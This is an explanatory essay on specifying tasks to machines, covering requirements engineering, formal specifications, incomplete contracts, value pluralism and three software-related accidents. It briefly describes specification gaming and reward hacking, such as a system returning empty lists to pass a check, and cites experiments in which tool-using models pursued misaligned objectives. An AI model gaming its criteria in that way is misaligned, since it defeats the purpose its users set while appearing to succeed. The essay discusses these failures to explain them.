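# Specifying complex human tasks to machines, and whether breaking them into parts helps

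## What does it mean to specify a task to a machine?

Specifying a task to a machine means telling it what counts as doing the task well. The specification can be a computer program, a numerical score, a set of worked examples or a sentence in English, and the machine can be anything from the controller of a ticket barrier to an AI system that writes software. In machine learning, where engineers train a system on data instead of programming each step, *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines specification as conveying to the system exactly what its designers want it to do. Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, and the branch of their field called requirements engineering supplies most of the vocabulary for discussing it.

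Ordinary speech does not separate the intent behind a task, its requirements, its specification and the finished work. The *intent* is what a person wants from the task, including what they have not said or not yet thought of. A *requirement* is a condition on the world that the finished task should bring about. A *specification* is a statement of what the machine must do, precise enough to check its work against. The finished work is whatever the machine delivers. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to carry a mug. Its designer wants the mug in a new place within a certain time, with neither the mug nor anything else broken. The designer writes a mathematical expression that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a misplaced mug. The robot's behaviour may match neither that expression nor what the designer wants.

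### From requirement to specification

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a small example to separate requirements from specifications. A zoo has chosen a turnstile with a coin slot, and someone must write the software that locks and unlocks it. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying and that anyone who has paid be able to enter. Both requirements concern people entering the zoo, but the software's electrical connection carries only four kinds of event: a coin goes in, a visitor pushes the barrier to a halfway position, a signal locks the barrier, and a signal unlocks it. The software therefore cannot observe a visitor entering, and it cannot make anyone insert a coin.

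Jackson and Zave therefore reason from the requirement to a specification by way of facts about the turnstile. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. A locked barrier will not move to the halfway position. If the software uses the lock to keep pushes from outnumbering coins, then at every moment

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and nobody gets in free. The resulting specification mentions only coins, pushes and the two signals. When a coin is in credit, the software must unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds. When pushes have caught up with coins, it must lock the barrier before the next push, and the time allowed for this comes straight out of the hydraulics: damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before another push, so the software has 760.

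Writing the requirement had already narrowed the intent. Jackson and Zave ask whether the zoo's problem is about a turnstile, admitting visitors, or the profits of the company that owns the zoo. If it is about profits, the developers might recommend free entry or selling the land. Someone has to decide how broadly to define the problem, and the written requirement records that decision. The requirement is also worded so that payments and entries need not alternate, because a teacher may want to put in the coins for a whole class first.

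### The relation D, S ⊢ R

The general form of the argument is

D, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S the specification and D the *domain assumptions*, the beliefs about the world that must hold if meeting the specification is to meet the requirement. The symbol ⊢, which logicians happen to call a turnstile, means that whatever stands to its right follows from whatever stands to its left. In words: if the world behaves as D describes and the machine behaves as S describes, R comes true. Jackson and Zave wrote E, for environment, where later authors write D. Zave places the mature version of the framework in an article the two published in 1997, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

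A valid derivation still leaves a good deal open, and each letter leaves open something different.

R may fail to capture the intent. Godfrey and colleagues regard it as always an approximation of what people want, because anything the engineers overlook, such as a flock of geese near a jet engine, may turn out to matter. R may also require more than any machine could guarantee. The zoo's second condition does so if read strictly, because a queue or a police cordon might keep a paying visitor out. Jackson and Zave weaken it to require only that the machine not prevent the visitor from entering.

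The assumptions D may be false, or true in one place and false in another. For a turnstile at a public park, Godfrey and colleagues assume that the fence is too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under, that the power stays on, and that the coin slot never fills up. Such a list has no obvious end. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so its specification refers to engine speed, on the assumption that engine speed rises when the driver presses the accelerator. Air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release with nobody's foot on the pedal, even though the controller met its specification exactly.

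The specification S leaves open how the machine does its job. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as enough information for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings, and the programmer still chooses the algorithm. Godfrey and colleagues add that S itself becomes informal for systems that learn their behaviour from data, so the relation can guide an argument about such a system but cannot serve as a proof.

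If R does not follow, Godfrey and colleagues suggest demanding more of the machine (S), assuming more about the world (D), or settling for a weaker requirement (R). For example, a traffic light that never shows green in two crossing directions does not by itself ensure that cars will not collide, but it does if the engineer assumes that drivers obey the signals and that their cars work. An engineer unwilling to trust drivers could instead specify steel walls that rise out of the road on red. This replaces an assumption in D with a demand in S, though the engineer must still trust the hardware and the power supply.

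### Verification and validation

*Verification* checks that the work meets the specification, and *validation* checks that the specification matches the intent. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, illustrates the difference with a building that only authorised people should enter. Under the specification, the computer unlocks the door when someone types a valid password. A program can do this and pass every verification, yet still admit outsiders if employees lend them their passwords. Easterbrook adds that the same program, with the same specification, might serve an office well and fail in a care home, where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

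Writers draw the line between verification and validation in slightly different places. Easterbrook counts showing that R follows from D and S as part of verification, and limits validation to asking whether the analysts have found all the relevant requirements and domain properties. On either usage, checking the program against the specification is the part a computer might take over, if the specification is precise enough. Validation requires someone to go back to the people who asked for the system and the place where they will use it.

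### The shared elements of two lists

Validation can go wrong even where the task is tiny and the outside world hardly enters. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses the request "find the shared elements from two lists". For this task GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. Put into English, it has two clauses:

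- if an element is in the result, then it is in both lists;
- no element occurs twice in the result.

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but a program that returned the empty list for every input would satisfy it, and Dafny could prove that it does. For example, the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] share the elements 2 and 3, so the correct result is [2, 3]. That result passes, but so does the empty list. The first clause constrains only the elements in the result, and an empty result has no elements that could violate it or repeat.

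Automated testing exposed the fault, which is fixed by replacing "implies" with "if and only if". The specification now says that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists. The result must therefore include 2 and 3, so the empty list fails.

| Result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | With "implies" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | passes | passes |
| [3, 2] | passes | passes |
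| [2] | passes | fails |
| [ ] | passes | fails |
| [2, 3, 3] | fails | fails |

A specification is *sound* if it rejects no acceptable result, and *complete* if it rejects every unacceptable one. GPT-4's version was sound but incomplete. Either property alone is easy to achieve with a useless specification, since accepting everything makes it sound and rejecting everything makes it complete.

Lahiri describes a way to estimate a specification's soundness and completeness before anyone has written the program. The tester collects some inputs with their correct outputs and confirms that the specification accepts each pair, which is evidence of soundness. The tester then alters the outputs and counts how many the specification rejects, which is evidence of completeness. The estimate is limited by the examples tested, since the specification may still reject correct outputs that nobody tried,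 and the altered outputs may not resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make. Even so, the method found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

Both definitions depend on the word "acceptable", and in Lahiri's view only the user can decide what it covers. In an exchange he reproduces, a tool prompts the user to say whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2]. The user answers no, which rules out repeats. If the answer had been yes, the clause against repeats would have made the specification unsound. Even the repaired specification accepts the result [3, 2] in the table, so it is still incomplete for a user who wanted the elements in their original order. Researchers now build tools that draft specifications automatically, but those drafts also need to be checked against what the user meant.

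### Four ways of conveying a task

Formal rules are only one means of conveying a task, and each of the usual means leaves something different unsaid.

- A program or formal rule fixes what happens in the cases its author foresaw, and leaves unsaid the purpose that would settle the others.
- A reward or score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the intent, such as points in a game or the number of tests a program passes. It leaves unsaid whatever the designer cares about and did not measure.
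- Examples show which results were right in particular cases, and leave unsaid which of their features made them right.
- A plain-language instruction leaves unsaid whatever the speaker takes for granted, often including which of two readings is the right one. Lahiri's instance is a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or, if every repeated number should go entirely, [1, 3, 4].

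Many systems combine these methods. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human judgements. In each, a person chose which of two videos looked more like a backflip. The system used these judgements as examples from which to learn a reward. Nobody had to write a definition of a backflip, but people judging videos can reward only what looks like one.

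A system may also meet the stated criterion while defeating its purpose. This is called *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking* when the criterion is a training reward or a grader. A simple example would be a system that returned empty lists because they reliably passed the shared-elements check.

### Decomposition

The tasks so far fit in a line or two. Jackson and Zave note that problems of realistic complexity will also have to be decomposed into simple problems and the solutions recombined. *Decomposition* means splitting a task into subtasks, each with its own specification and check. The *interface* between two subtasks is what each may assume about the other and must supply to it. Suppose a shop wants to write to its loyal customers, defined as those who bought something in each of the last two years. One subtask extracts a list of names for each year, another finds the names on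 both lists, and a third writes the letters. The second subtask is the two-list problem again. Its interface with the extraction step includes the condition that a customer's name is spelled the same way in both years.

People expect breaking a task into parts to help because small parts are easier to check. "Return the names on both lists" has an obvious test, unlike "write to our loyal customers". A reader is more likely to notice a missing "only if" in two clauses than in two hundred pages, although the expert reviewers missed it even in two clauses. A failed check on a small part also shows where to look for the fault. Van Lamsweerde presents the logical version of the idea as a tree, with specifications and assumptions at the bottom. Each higher requirement follows from the statements beneath it, up to the concern that started the project. Much of the work on *scalable oversight*, the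 search for methods that let people supervise AI work too large or too hard for them to check directly, relies on a similar hope that someone who cannot judge the whole may still be able to judge each piece. Judging the pieces is enough only if the *composition claim* holds, which is that if every subtask meets its own specification, the whole task meets its requirement.

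## Why can people not write down everything they want from a complex task?

The fault in GPT-4's shared-elements specification was a slip, fixed by changing one connective. Other gaps remain however careful the writer is. People may be unable to put what they want into words, or the list of relevant conditions may be endless. Thinking of everything may take more effort than it saves. People sometimes form a preference only when they see a result, and sometimes the people behind a task disagree. More effort closes some of these gaps but does little for others, which matters to anyone deciding whether to invest in a longer specification.

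### Knowing without being able to tell

Most cyclists cannot explain how they keep their balance, and some ride perfectly well with a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used such cases to argue that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride, and knows those acts only through what they contribute to it. Attending to the acts spoils the performance, as when a player looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke.

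People can also recognise faces better than they can describe them. Almost any description of a friend would fit millions of strangers, yet most people can pick the friend out at a glance. In Polanyi's day, the British police kept a file of slides showing 550 facial features, from which a witness chose the closest eyes, lips and chin. The police used the composite picture only as one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking.

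People can recognise a face or balance on a bicycle without being able to explain how. The difficulty of explaining recognition causes more trouble when specifying a task, because a specification has to say what counts as a good result but leaves the method open. Nobody has to explain balancing to ask for a machine that rides a bicycle without falling over. But someone who wants a condolence letter in the right tone may be able to recognise that tone only when they read it.

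With effort, people can write down more of what a skill involves, but there is no assurance that they can write down all of it. Motion studies, which analyse skilled movement, identify some of the acts that make up a skill and can be useful in training. Polanyi considers them always incomplete, because nobody acquires a skill by learning its fragments and the learner must also discover the knack of coordinating them. This shows that a description does not make its reader skilful, but it does not show that a complete description is impossible. Polanyi himself allows that people may find out how they stay upright on a bicycle. People can also judge results they cannot describe, which is how human judgements of videos could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

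### Conditions that never run out

Suppose someone going on holiday asks a neighbour to water the garden every evening. The neighbour shouldn't do it after heavy rain, during a hosepipe ban, or if wasps have nested beside the tap, and anyone could add more exceptions. AI researchers call this the *qualification problem*, meaning that no one can list all the preconditions an action needs to have its intended effect. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) illustrates it with a puzzle about crossing a river by boat. A rowing boat can be used only if the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken and fit each other. Adding enough of these qualifications makes the rule for using a boat almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another.

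The *frame problem* is the difficulty of describing in formal logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. For example, rowing across the river moves the boat but does not repaint it or change the day of the week. This differs from the qualification problem, which is about what must be in place before the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved the technical version for logic-based AI, although philosophers have taken it as a sign of a wider problem about knowledge.

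The list of qualifications can never be finished, but an author can do without it. McCarthy proposes circumscription, a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. Under this rule, the reasoner assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If nothing in the story implies that the oars are missing, the reasoner concludes that the boat can be used. The same rule excludes the answer that the travellers could take a helicopter. As McCarthy says, these conclusions are conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. A cautious program might look for further facts before acting on them.

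In the notation D, S ⊢ R, the rule adds to D the assumption that nothing else is wrong. The neighbour's instruction works the same way if it reads "water the garden every evening unless something prevents it". This is short enough to write down, but the neighbour has to recognise that wasps are one of the things that can prevent watering.

### The price of foresight

Economists and legal scholars have long studied why contracts have gaps, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their answers to AI. The ideal is a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the person doing the work receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall well short. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it has no terms excusing the seller if a hurricane destroys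 the crop, or the buyer if the peas arrive rotten.

Sometimes the parties did not think of the contingency. They may also have thought of it and decided that a clause was not worth the trouble. If a clause costs c to think through and draft, and without it there is a probability p of losing an amount L, it pays for itself only when

pL > c

Suppose a lawyer would charge $50 to write the hurricane clause, which would guard against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the $200. The clause would save 20 cents on average, so a sensible buyer leaves it out. The buyer would also leave out a thousand similar clauses for the same reason, since drafting them all would cost $50,000. But together those omissions would cost $200 on average, the full price of the peas. An author can therefore be right to omit each clause and still face a serious risk from all the omissions combined.

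Some gaps in a contract remain however much the parties spend on writing it, because a court may be unable to verify a fact or the parties may find no unambiguous words for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see similar gaps in the rewards that engineers write for learning systems, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Designers may fail to foresee a situation, decide that covering it would take too much engineering, or want a reward that no known technique can implement. They may also leave gaps on purpose, as contracting parties do when they expect to renegotiate once they know more.

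Adding a reward for what is easy to specify can even make the result worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who considered paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Creative problem-solving is harder to measure than test scores, so the payment draws teachers' effort away from it and toward raising scores. A fixed salary may serve the school better.

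Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply terms that the parties never wrote. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person hired to carry boxes across a room, each rewarded only for boxes delivered. When a vase appears in the way, the robot ignores it, while the person walks around it because breaking it could mean a bill, a lost job, a damaged reputation or a sense of shame. Implied terms also protect the worker, who need not finish the job if the employer locks her out. Both sides can leave gaps in a contract because they know roughly how others would fill them.

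Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think people can no more write these customs down for the machine than they can write a complete contract, because the right answer changes with the setting. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred and believe that breaking it would harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that any robust solution would need machines that can use norms from outside the task, as the worker does. That was in 2018, before language models had learned much of human custom from text.

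People can therefore close most of the gaps that come from limited foresight, but doing so takes a lot of effort. It takes more effort when the task is unfamiliar, because there are fewer customs to fall back on.

### Wants that form on seeing results

People paint a test patch on the wall because they cannot judge from a colour card whether they will like the room. In *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) similarly argued against the view that engineers should finish a specification before anyone starts to build. They give the example of a stack, a store from which a program always takes the most recently added item. If the programmer builds it as an array, a block of memory of fixed size, the specification has to change to include a maximum depth that nobody had asked for. An experienced engineer might foresee that limit.

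Their other argument is that implementation can reveal features the client had not thought to want. A programmer who needs a search command for a text editor may reuse an existing pattern-matching routine that happens to accept wild cards, symbols that stand for any characters. Wild cards are then added to the specification because the routine already supports them.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed something similar while people were working out their criteria. They recruited nine practitioners who had built products on language models, and gave them a model's output for 100 tweets. The model had been told to name up to three well-known people or other entities in each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria in plain English, collected their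 thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades, and chose automatic checks that agreed with those grades. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Shankar and colleagues called what they saw *criteria drift*. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading the outputs changed their criteria. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but later wanted to require this only of most entities. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant. One person twice reported giving a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

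Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled after another hour, because participants were fitting them to the behaviour of one particular model, and a different model could make them revise the criteria again. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover what their pupils get wrong.

The study gives good reason to think that grading changes criteria, but much less support for the stronger conclusion, which Shankar and colleagues also draw, that nobody can completely determine the criteria before seeing outputs. Nine people in short sessions are weak evidence that something is impossible. All of them started from a task that the researchers supplied, and someone with their own project may begin with a firmer idea of what they want. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is also ambiguous, because the participants may have discovered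 what they wanted or lowered their standard to what the model could deliver.

Thinking longer before the first result is therefore a poor substitute for seeing one, which can take little effort. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that software teams had succeeded both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. They proposed that the most important feature of both methods is that the final implementation is the second time somebody has thought carefully through the problem. Clients can close much of the gap between what they write down and what they want by putting effort into early trials, but a later result may still make them want something new.

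### Several people with different wants

Two participants in the EvalGen study had a rule against hashtags but meant different things by it. When the output contained #Nike, one did not want Nike extracted at all, while the other wanted Nike in the list without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which searched for the hashtag character and so suited only the second. A short conversation would have revealed the difference, and the two could have written separate rules.

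Conversation does less when people understand each other and still disagree. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe ask an assistant to book their office outing, and rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | hill walk | museum | boat trip |
| Ben | museum | boat trip | hill walk |
| Chloe | boat trip | hill walk | museum |

Ana and Chloe prefer the walk to the museum, Ana and Ben prefer the museum to the boat, and Ben and Chloe prefer the boat to the walk. Whatever the assistant books, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this general type are not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of modest conditions in every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on this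 work when they argue that any coherent measure of social welfare needs a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and so will inevitably conflict with some people's values.

The assistant could easily receive a complete specification, such as "book the museum", but no further detail would turn it into what all three people wanted. Before there is a single intent to specify, someone has to decide whose preference to set aside, or the group has to agree on a procedure such as taking turns.

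### The specification trap

Some writers think people cannot fully specify a task that touches on deeply held values, however much they draft, test or negotiate. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed encoding of human values is enough for *robust alignment*, by which Spizzirri means that an AI system keeps the same moral commitments as it gains abilities and tools and enters unfamiliar situations. The argument covers hand-written rewards, written principles that developers train a model to follow, and preferences learned from people. It combines three ideas from philosophy.

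Spizzirri's argument begins with David Hume's observation that facts alone never imply what ought to be. A person who prefers answer A to answer B may be acting on a moral conviction, a whim, a wish to conform or a misreading of the answers, and the record of the choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri infers that more such records cannot reveal what the system ought to value. One could use the data to estimate each person's utility function, a numerical score for every outcome, but Spizzirri considers the assumption that people have such a function to be already a judgement about what values are like.

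A utility function ranks every outcome against every other. If Isaiah Berlin was right about *value pluralism*, the idea that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure, then no such ranking exists. Engineers can keep several objectives separate and discard only those options that are worse than another option on at least one objective and better on none. Spizzirri grants that this is an improvement, but the system must eventually act, and choosing among the remaining options requires the weighting that the engineers had tried to avoid.

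The last premise is what Spizzirri calls the *extended frame problem*. A widely used AI system changes the world for which its developers wrote the values, and as it does, words come to cover things that nobody had distinguished. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If it later becomes able to produce clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer, the original encoding does not specify whether the developers meant clear explanations or faithful ones. This problem is only distantly related to the technical frame problem, so progress on that problem does not solve it. But Spizzirri easily distinguishes clear explanations from faithful ones, and developers could write that distinction into a revised specification. The premise is therefore mainly an objection to specifications that nobody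 revises.

Spizzirri accepts that each problem has partial remedies but argues that they undermine one another. Richer data about people's choices also contains more of their conflicts. Keeping several objectives separate helps only while the objectives keep their meaning. Collecting new data does not help if people express their new preferences in the old vocabulary. On this account, these problems become a trap when a specification stops changing in response to the activity it governs. Periodic retraining replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", since the system pursues a fixed target between updates. An *open* specification would allow both the target and the concepts behind it to change as the system operates.

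Spizzirri offers the thesis that every fixed specification must fail as a prediction that a counterexample would refute, and does not claim to have proved it. As evidence, Spizzirri cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models with access to tools pursued misaligned objectives far more often than ordinary supervised tests would suggest. These results fit the thesis, but a more ordinary failure of training could also explain them, and there was no open system to compare them with. Spizzirri also acknowledges the force of the objection that "open specification" names a solution nobody has yet produced.

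For most purposes, the best reply is that a bounded task needs an adequate specification, not a complete theory of value. A company that wants its parcels sorted can say so, which supplies the "ought" that no record of past choices could. The specification need only separate acceptable results from unacceptable ones, so two results can both pass even if they can't be compared on a common scale. If the job ends on Friday, its terms have little time to change meaning. Spizzirri agrees with much of this, and says that a closed specification is often adequate for a tool with a bounded task and outside monitoring.

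The reply is weaker where a task is narrow but still involves many conflicts between values. Spizzirri's example of such a conflict is content moderation, where a system must weigh free expression against safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. A written policy may be enough to decide most posts, with the hardest left to a human reviewer. If the platform then removes the reviewer to save money, the same policy has to cover the hardest posts too.

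## What have specification failures in software shown?

Investigators can often trace a software accident to one belief, one clause or one missing check, so accident reports show which gaps in a specification mattered. In terms of the relation D, S ⊢ R, an accident can happen because a domain assumption in D was false, because the specification S demanded the wrong thing, or because the program did not satisfy a correct S. The remedy depends on which of these went wrong, and the official reports on three accidents of the 1990s identify different kinds of failure.

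### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. For nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, the aircraft's computers had blocked two of the devices meant to slow it down.

One was the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings so that the wings stop lifting and the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. The other was the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight, so the computers must release them only after landing. But the computers could not observe a landing directly, just as the zoo's turnstile software could not observe a visitor entering. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*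 (1994) lists the signs they used instead:

- The spoilers extend if each of the two main landing legs carries at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both legs carry that load.

The devices must never work in the air, and they must work on the runway when the crew selects them. The first requirement relies on assuming that an aircraft in flight has neither weight on its landing gear legs nor spinning wheels. The second relies on assuming that an aircraft on the runway soon has both, which was false at Warsaw.

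The crew had been warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also had a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, against a limit of 10. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The pilot had banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched first, 770 metres along a runway of 2,800 metres. The left leg did not register a load until the 1,525-metre mark. The wheel-speed condition did not help either, because it required fast-turning wheels on both legs and the tyres were aquaplaning, riding on a film of water instead of gripping the runway, probably from the start.

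The spoilers were fully up two seconds after the left leg registered, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. By then the aircraft could not stop on the runway. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would have stopped at or just before the runway's end if the same braking had begun when the right wheels touched.

The wheel brakes were also slow, but the commission explains this inconsistently, describing the brakes as independent of the 72-knot condition in one passage and as waiting for the wheels to reach that speed in another. Warsaw therefore illustrates a false assumption more clearly in the spoilers and reversers than in the brakes.

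The accident also had causes outside the software. The Main Commission gave the cause as the crew's incorrect decisions and actions, because they continued a fast landing, far down the runway and with too much tailwind, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It treated the aircraft's design as a contributing factor, along with a manual that did not explain how much extra runway a faster landing needs. Nothing in its findings suggests that the computers broke their own rules for the spoilers and reversers. The computers met S, but R was not met because part of D was false.

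The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override that would let pilots deploy both devices whatever the sensors indicated. The override would replace an assumption about the landing legs with the assumption that pilots know whether they have landed, which can also be wrong. The commission believed that after the right leg touched, this crew wrongly thought both legs were down.

### Ariane 5, 1996

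The assumption that failed at Warsaw had been part of the A320's design from the start, whereas the one that failed on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 had been true for years on an older rocket, Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two identical units of this system, one active and one as a backup, with practically the same software as on Ariane 4.

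The fault began in a calculation that the flight did not need. Before launch, each unit aligns itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, engineers had let this alignment continue for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same. The alignment calculation therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

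Software on the Ariane 5 rocket calculated the *horizontal bias*, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software held it in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent very large numbers, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large to convert. The conversion caused an error that no code handled.

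Engineers had anticipated this kind of error. They had identified seven variables that might cause it but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They had reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three within range. The horizontal bias stayed within range on Ariane 4's path but exceeded it on Ariane 5's. The source code contained no reference to a justification, so the assumption was, in the board's word, "obscured" from outside reviewers.

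An overflow in an unneeded calculation destroyed a rocket because of how the specification required errors to be handled. A unit that detected such an error had to report it, record it and shut down its processor. This makes sense for random hardware faults, since a healthy backup can take over. But both units were running the same software on the same flight, so the same error shut down the backup and, about 0.05 seconds later, the active unit. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles fully to one side to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

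Two assumptions in D were therefore false: that the horizontal bias would stay within range, and that an error meant broken hardware. The board found that the unit's supplier "was only following the specification given to it" when it designed the processor to stop on an error. It also found that the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, so someone checking the software against those documents had no figure to compare with the assumption about horizontal bias. The board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" in the software.

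The accident can also be described as a programming mistake, since protecting one more conversion would have prevented it, and the board did recommend checking the range of every variable. But the engineers had deliberately left that conversion unprotected for a reason that was good on Ariane 4, and a programmer who had only the specification could not have known that the reason no longer held.

The board concluded that engineers could have exposed the fault by placing a unit on a turntable and feeding it signals simulating the expected flight. Nobody ran such a test, mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, the project replaced the real units with software models, partly because it considered the units fully qualified on their own. The board saw a definite risk in assuming that tests of the unit alone, or its record on Ariane 4,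 had validated it for Ariane 5.

### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, because software violated a correct specification. When the spacecraft reached Mars on 23 September 1999, its lowest point should have been 226 kilometres above the surface. Later estimates put it at 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft could not survive below 80.

During its nine-month journey, the Mars Climate Orbiter fired small thrusters to slow the spinning wheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also nudged it off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of each nudge and wrote it to a file, which navigators used to work out the spacecraft's path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that an interface specification required the file to be in newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the software wrote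 it in pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software allowed for less than a quarter of each firing's real effect. The firings were also 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators had expected, because sunlight pressed unevenly on the spacecraft's lopsided solar panel.

In *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), NASA attributed the loss of the spacecraft to a verification and validation process that had not confirmed that the navigation software met its requirements. The engineers who wrote the interface specification had done their job, and more careful drafting of the units would have changed nothing. A tester could have caught the error by comparing one line of the software's output file with a calculation by hand. NASA's investigators had found that the developers did not properly use the specification in building or testing the software, and that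 nobody appeared to have tested it from end to end. They also thought the team needed more training in why following the specification mattered.

The project also missed several later chances to find the error. File-format faults kept the navigators from using the file for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, they could see that something was wrong, but they pursued the problem by email instead of through the formal procedure for reporting anomalies. Their tracking measurements could not directly detect most of each thruster's push, because it was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth. The spacecraft's own software used the correct units and transmitted the velocity changes to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

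The navigators' software relied on a false domain assumption, that the file was in newton-seconds. For the other team, the same statement was a specification. If one program isn't verified against its specification, the next program can therefore rely on a false assumption about the world.

### Errors that never became accidents

A handful of well-known accidents cannot show how often each kind of failure happens, because accidents become well known for being deadly or expensive. *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) used a more systematic sample, the software errors that engineers found while assembling and testing two space probes, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classified 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors arose most commonly from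 mismatches between the written requirements and those the spacecraft needed in order to work, and from misunderstandings of how the software connected with the rest of the system.

These errors resemble the failures at Warsaw and on Ariane 5, where the software met a specification that did not suit its surroundings. But Lutz's sample probably exaggerates their share of programming errors in general, because programmers tend to catch ordinary coding slips when they test each piece by itself, before joining the pieces. Errors that survive to the last stages of testing are more likely to be those that a test against the written specification cannot reveal. Lutz's results also show that testing the assembled system can work, because the engineers caught these errors before the software went into use.

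In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated systems such as spacecraft after deployment, and that even a good process can't find them all early. Thinking a problem through twice, as Berry and Wing advise, would catch some of these requirements sooner, but it may still miss those that only become apparent in flight.

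### What a proof of correctness establishes

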